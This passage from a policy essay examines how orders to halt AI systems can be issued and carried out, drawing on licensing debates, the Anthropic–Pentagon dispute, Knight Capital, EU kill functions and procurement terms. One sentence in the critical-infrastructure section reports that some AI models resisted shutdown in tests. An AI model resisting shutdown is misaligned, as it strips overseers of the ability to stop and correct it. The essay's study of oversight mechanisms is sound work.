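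FRONTIER has changed considerably since the summer. It grew out of a larger draft, the Great American AI Act, which would, for three years, have overridden state laws on AI model development. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought overriding state laws would make it do more harm than good. None of the three current congressional proposals would override stronger state laws.

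### Voluntary review and prior approval

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for the US government to examine powerful AI models before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) reports that the government could get access for up to 30 days. Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* notes that the order expressly creates no licensing, permitting or approval requirement.

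Hashim and colleagues nonetheless describe MONITOR's licensing system as formalising the administration's current approach. That description makes sense after the June directive, because a company that skipped a voluntary review would know that the Commerce Department could respond with an export order. The review may therefore feel compulsory even though no law requires it.

The public can't easily judge how the White House's review framework works. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House planned to share the details only with companies that might take part. A month later, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It makes sense to keep some tests secret, since a published list of hacking exercises could help companies train their models to pass, but the rules on who may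 delay a model, and for how long, don't need the same secrecy.

In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights has proposed requiring advance approval for powerful models, which would take legislation. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers and has no legal power to block a release. Refusing approval could protect British users by keeping a model off the British market, but an American company could still train the model and use it in the United States.

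### The case for licensing

Licensing puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows most about its model and has most to gain from releasing it. Governments already use this approach for new medicines and passenger aircraft. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and other organisations asked the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. They argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what the companies choose to disclose. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once publicly advocated licensing for powerful models.

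However, a licensing system depends on the people who check the applications. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement to test models before release would be effective only to the extent that the Commerce Department's testing centre had the staff and tools to keep up. It suggests that, with about five frontier companies to assess, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. If the centre fell behind, a strict licensing system would delay safe models, and officials would face growing pressure to approve models without proper review.

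The centre also needs independence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A president who could influence which models received licences could favour a friendly company or punish a critic. Licensing therefore needs published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal, and the current confidential process is a poor basis for that.

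### The case for requiring a court order

Requiring a judge's approval for a halt could protect companies from political orders, because a judge is harder to pressure than an agency official and has to hear the company's side. That would have been valuable in June, when Anthropic said it had received no detailed written explanation. Courts can grant interim orders quickly, so not every halt would have to wait for a full trial.

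The government's burden of proof is the more serious difficulty. If a faulty model would do 100 times as much harm as a sound one would do good, then by the earlier comparison of mistaken halts and mistaken delays, a halt makes sense whenever the probability of a serious fault is above about 1%. A judge who required the government to show that a catastrophe was more likely than not would refuse a halt whenever that probability was between 1% and 50%.

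The word "imminent" in Anthropic's draft adds to the problem. A model might help someone build a weapon a year before the attack, so a halt allowed only once the danger was imminent could come too late to prevent that help. If the government had credible evidence of a severe risk, a better rule might let the court grant a short halt while both sides gathered more evidence. But estimates of harm from disasters that have never happened are easy to inflate, and an official could use a large enough number to justify stopping almost anything.

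### The case for leaving the decision to companies

Developers know their models best and can stop them fastest. OpenAI had the agents' records, and Anthropic turned off two models within hours. A regulator would have to obtain access, understand an unfamiliar system and then write an order that avoided unnecessary damage. The companies also have their own reasons to be careful, since a disaster could drive away customers and lead to harsher laws.

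Yet OpenAI had all these advantages when the Hugging Face breach happened. It had the information and the authority to stop the tests, but it discovered how serious the problem was only after outsiders had become victims. Competition also discourages companies from stopping. A company that pauses for six weeks loses ground to its rivals and reduces the overall danger only slightly, which is a reason to prefer a rule that applies to all of them. Anthropic has said it wants the government to be able to "block unsafe deployments" through a fair statutory process, in a statement quoted in EINPresswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

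Amodei's November article proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and a government power to block risky training. It also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help to build the next one. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that companies shape regulation to suit themselves. Such rules could protect the companies that asked for them, because a large company can afford a department to handle licences and audits and a new competitor may not be able to.

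This is a good reason to limit the rules to the few companies that train the most capable models, as the $500 million revenue threshold in Lieu's bill does, but a weaker reason to have no rules. Companies can also capture regulation by making it too weak, and safety advocates suspected something like this when they read Anthropic's own draft. Having no regulator would prevent capture, but it would leave the decision to the firms.

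## What does it take for an order to stop to be carried out?

A stop order binds people, so an AI system keeps running until somebody acts on the order. For an order to work, several things have to go right:

- Somebody notices that the system is going wrong.
- The message reaches a person with the power to stop it.
- That person has a technical means of stopping it.
- The system comes to rest in a safe state.
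- The work continues by other means.
- Somebody makes a separate decision before the system restarts.

The benefits officer's warning fails at the second step. But an organisation with all the legal power it needs can still fail at nearly every other step, as an American brokerage did in 2012.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its automated order router began buying and selling shares that no customer had asked for. Knight owned the router and was free to disconnect it at any time.

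According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, Knight had just installed new software on the router. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The missed server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders reactivated it. The function should have stopped trading once it had filled a customer's order, but Knight had moved the part that kept count and never retested the function. The router produced about 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

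Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Disconnecting the router before the market opened would have cost very little.

When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. They were on the loop, but their monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The limit also could not block orders.

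The technology team then looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which reactivated the old function on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for halting the router and no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. Yet one of its trading groups already had a control that automatically shut down certain strategies if they lost too much money.

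By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or roughly $10 million for each of the 45 minutes the orders ran. If the losses had built up evenly, a halt after five minutes would have limited them to about $50 million, but a halt that took an hour would have come after the orders had already stopped.

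Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the first under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access (SEC, 2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's staff tried to understand the fault before stopping the system. The firm was losing $10 million a minute, so it would have been much cheaper to disconnect the router first and investigate afterwards. Staff naturally hesitate, because a halt has a definite cost and the fault might be small. A firm can therefore decide in advance by setting a loss or a number of trades at which staff must disconnect, whether or not they know the cause. A slower system allows more time. If the benefits office's fraud score wrongly holds 50 payments a week, a halt that takes two days is tolerable, but one that takes six months isn't.

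### Kill functions in EU trading rules

The EU's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have the kind of switch that Knight lacked. Its chapter on *Resilience of Trading Systems* defines this "kill functionality" as the ability to immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader or client, is responsible for each order. This would have helped Knight's staff, who could not quickly work out where their positions were coming from.

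ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer to firms from the EU's financial markets regulator, explains that they don't have to connect all their systems to one button. A firm may combine switches with procedures to suit its systems, but "a single decision" must be enough to withdraw all its orders immediately. The rule therefore covers the organisation as well as the software. A firm with excellent switches would still break it if five managers had to agree before anyone used them.

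The regulation also covers the steps before and after the switch, and most of its requirements correspond to something that went wrong at Knight.

| Step | Knight in 2012 | EU rules on algorithmic trading |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the fault | Unread e-mails and a screen without alarms | Real-time alerts within five seconds |
| Reaching a person with power | Senior staff saw the positions but had no guidance on when to disconnect | Compliance staff can use the kill function themselves or directly contact someone who can |
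| Stopping the system | No procedure for halting the router | One decision withdraws all orders |
| Reaching a safe state | An attempted repair spread the fault | The firm can shut down its algorithms without causing disorderly trading |

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to have their own kill function. A venue must be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member is technically unable to do so, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or if the market operator or the public authority has suspended trading. A regulator's decision can therefore take effect even if the firm is confused, unreachable or unwilling. The AI Act has no close equivalent, because its stop function is for the person overseeing the system, while an authority's order goes to the company.

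A kill function can't reverse completed trades, so it would have helped Knight only if somebody had used it early. It also works unusually well in finance because every order has to pass through an exchange. Many AI systems have no such gateway, but some do, including the benefits office's software. It can hold or release money only through the office's payment system, so a switch there would work even if the software company didn't respond.

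### Stop-work authority on oil rigs

A trading firm can give its kill function to a few specialists, but on an oil rig anyone on board could be the first to notice a danger. Since 2013, US offshore safety rules have required operators to give all personnel "stop-work authority", which lets them stop work that creates an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm.

The rules are more complete than anything comparable for AI. Workers must be able to stop a job "without fear of reprisal", and they don't need to prove that an accident would have happened. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately, and the person in charge of the job must make sure it stops in a safe and orderly way. Work may resume only when the person with "ultimate work authority" on the facility decides that the danger has passed, and that person must record the decision in writing.

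Workers may not use this authority when it matters most. BP and Transocean had stop-work policies in April 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven people. Hours earlier, a pressure test had given abnormal readings. The crew and BP's representatives accepted a mistaken explanation for them, and nobody stopped the job. In a survey that Transocean commissioned shortly before the disaster, 46% of crew members felt that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. But fear can't be the whole explanation, since people who think a test has succeeded have no reason to stop work.

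The rig's emergency equipment also failed. After the explosion, a supervisor pressed the button that should have disconnected the rig from the well. The control panel indicated that the system had worked, but the rig stayed attached.

Airlines have better figures on how often people use a power to stop. They generally require pilots to abandon a landing and fly around again if the aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise unstable below a certain height. In 2017 the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety organisation, reported that pilots continued to land after about 97% of unstable approaches. Most of these landings end safely, so pilots may learn from experience that they can ignore the rule. Somebody overseeing an AI system could easily learn the same lesson, because most of the odd outputs they let through will be harmless.

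These pilots have training, legal authority, a clear threshold and a manoeuvre they practise regularly, and they still rarely stop. An organisation that gives its staff the power to halt an AI system should therefore expect them to use that power too little. It could check its records for cases that passed the threshold without a halt, as airlines do with flight data, and ask why nobody stopped the system. It could also publicly support people whose halts turn out to be unnecessary.

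### What a public buyer needs in its contract

Most public offices buy or rent their AI systems, so their power to stop a system depends partly on the contract. In *The Difference Between an AI Control and a Description of One*, the lawyers Loring and Baptista (2026) suggest checking eight elements of any control: its trigger, the person who acts, their information, their authority, the timing, the evidence it leaves, the response to a problem, and the feedback into later practice. They write that if a warning ends up with someone who cannot suspend the system, the escalation path only describes how the problem gets stuck.

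For the benefits office, a useful contract would include at least these terms:

- **Access to logs.** The office can see the scores and outcomes for all claims without asking the supplier, and hears in advance about any change to the model or its threshold.
- **A right to suspend.** A named official can have the score switched off within hours, without first proving that the supplier broke the contract.
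- **A fallback.** The case software keeps working without the score, so that staff can assess claims by hand.
- **An exit plan.** The supplier hands over the office's data in a usable form and helps with the move to another system.
- **Control over restarting.** The supplier can't switch the score back on, even through an update, until the official agrees in writing.

An office will also hesitate to act on early evidence if it must keep paying the full fee while the software is off, or owes compensation for stopping it. US federal contracts often address this with a stop-work clause, which lets the government's contracting officer order a supplier to stop for up to 90 days. After that, the government must let the work resume, end the contract or agree on an extension with the supplier. The supplier can't refuse to stop, but it can claim certain costs. This seems a fair compromise, since the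 public covers some of the cost of stopping and the supplier is protected from an endless suspension.

Small buyers may find it hard to get such terms. A town of 20,000 people has little influence over a large software company, which may offer the same contract to everyone. Arthur Sidney, who proposed the Institutional Authority Test, told Imminent that African countries could get better terms by negotiating as a bloc through the African Union. Towns could do the same through joint purchasing.

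Even a large buyer depends on the supplier if the model runs on the supplier's servers. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 to comply with an export order, its customers had no say. A contract could have entitled them to notice or compensation, but it couldn't have kept the models running.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, centred on a supplier's influence over its product. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon had used special versions of Anthropic's model Claude since March 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the Pentagon insisted on a contract that allowed all lawful uses.

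Anthropic refused on 26 February 2026. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, announced that military contractors could no longer do business with Anthropic. A few days later, he formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

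The Pentagon argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation, but it did not answer Anthropic's evidence that the company had no way to do this. After delivering a model, Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" the model. The two prohibitions were only contractual promises, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

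The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene during use. In 2025 it refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government and other companies to fix this. Two customers of the same supplier can therefore have very different amounts of control, depending on which version they use and where it runs.

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the legal definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. Lin objected to the wider punishment but noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

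A month later, Anthropic lost a separate case over a designation under a broader procurement law from 2018. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled two to one that the Pentagon could exclude Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the majority opinion that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to block uses the department considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

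Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the law was not meant to cover a contractor that openly enforces limits on how its product is used. She also warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

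On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. The exclusion has stayed in force throughout because the court refused in April to suspend it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

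The majority's point about new versions seems right, and it applies to any buyer. A supplier can't switch off a copy on the buyer's own servers, but the copy gradually becomes outdated, and every replacement depends on the supplier's choices. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this dependence creates when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. However, a supplier that openly refuses two uses in advance is less dangerous than one with a hidden switch, because the buyer has time to look for another supplier.

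The dispute also shows how dependence can slow compliance with an order to stop. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude on the day of the president's announcement, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within about a week. The agency responsible for US nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders to Anthropic. The Pentagon, which objected most strongly to Claude, took more than seven months.

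Part of the delay was deliberate, because the president had allowed the Pentagon six months. But the Pentagon also missed its own end-of-August target because Claude was built into several systems, including the intelligence platform Maven, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report based on the BBC's. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the move away from Claude was still under way. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude.

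Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of Palantir, which runs Maven, said the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar has a commercial interest in saying so. If he is right, the transition period prevented disruption, but the Pentagon could hardly have relied on it if Claude had started giving dangerous answers in March. A buyer therefore needs an emergency fallback as well as a plan for an orderly exit.

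### Shutdown rules for critical infrastructure

A legislature could require such a fallback where a failure would be most dangerous. In 2025, Montana passed a Right to Compute Act that covers AI systems controlling critical infrastructure, such as power plants. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to be able to disable the AI and return to human control. The enacted text instead requires a reasonable risk management policy that takes recognised standards into account, though some summaries of the law still mention a compulsory shutdown mechanism. A sensible operator would include a shutdown plan in the policy, but could probably comply without one.

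The rest of Montana's act may make stop orders harder to issue. It allows state and local governments to restrict the private use of computing for lawful purposes only if the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. An official who ordered a company to switch off an AI system might have to meet that test in court. Preventing a power cut would presumably count as a compelling interest, but the official would also have to show that no narrower restriction would work, which is difficult in the first hours of an emergency.

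A law on shutdown should require operators to test the shutdown mechanism as well as write a plan. Some AI models have resisted shutdown in tests, so the mechanism should work without the model's cooperation. A power plant could, for example, let staff physically disconnect the AI from the controls and run the plant manually.

### Published models and foreign servers

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download the model and run it, so no order can stop every copy. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model ten days before Italy's data protection authority acted against its chatbot in January 2025. The order applied to DeepSeek's own service, so other companies could still run R1 on their own computers. In 2023, somebody leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model, which Meta had meant to share only with approved researchers.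 Meta sent takedown requests, but copies continued to circulate.

A stop order against a published model can still bind companies that offer the model as a service, and large download sites would probably remove it. Most people use AI through companies that offer it as a service, so the order could greatly reduce the model's use. It would do little against a criminal group that already had a copy, so for the most dangerous models, a government would have to act before publication.

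Foreign companies can also ignore an order. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition database from billions of photographs it collected online. In 2022 the Italian, Greek and French data protection authorities each fined it €20 million and ordered it to stop processing data about their countries' residents. In September 2024 the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million and observed that the earlier penalties did not seem to have changed its conduct. Clearview had no office in the EU and maintained that EU law did not apply to it.

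The Dutch authority said it would look into holding Clearview's directors personally liable. It also warned that Dutch organisations would break the law by using the service. Targeting users is more promising, because a regulator can inspect and fine a local police force or shop even when it can't reach the supplier. A regulator could also act through app stores, payment companies and internet providers, if the law lets it give them orders. In the DeepSeek case, Italian law did not let the regulator give orders to internet providers.

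### Dependence and disuse

A regulator with full legal power over a system may also be unable to stop it because too many people need it. In December 2019, the High Court in London found that errors in Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software, could create false shortfalls in branch accounts. The Post Office had prosecuted hundreds of branch managers over such shortfalls. After the ruling, it kept using a later version for years because thousands of branches couldn't operate without it. Horizon isn't an AI system, but a government that let one AI model handle all its benefit payments would be in the same position.

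When an organisation depends on an AI system, an authority can sometimes stop only part of it. The authority could let the model finish existing cases but give it no new ones, or prohibit only the decisions that do the most harm. It could also set a date for complete withdrawal, so that the organisation has to build an alternative. Requiring that alternative before the system goes into use is much easier, because staff still know how to do the work themselves.

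Finally, an organisation can lose its ability to stop a system by never using it, which is one form of what Sidney calls authority drift. The manager with the power to suspend the fraud score retires, and nobody appoints a successor. The password expires, or an update moves the switch to a part of the software that only the supplier can open. The written procedure still looks sound, so the office may not discover any of this until it needs to stop the score.

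Regular drills can prevent this. EU trading rules require firms to test their business continuity arrangements every year, and the benefits office could do something similar. An officer would report an invented fault without warning, and the office would measure how long staff took to reach the right manager, switch off the score and start assessing claims by hand. If the drill took nine days, a real fault that wrongly held 50 payments a week would delay about 64 people's payments before the score was switched off.
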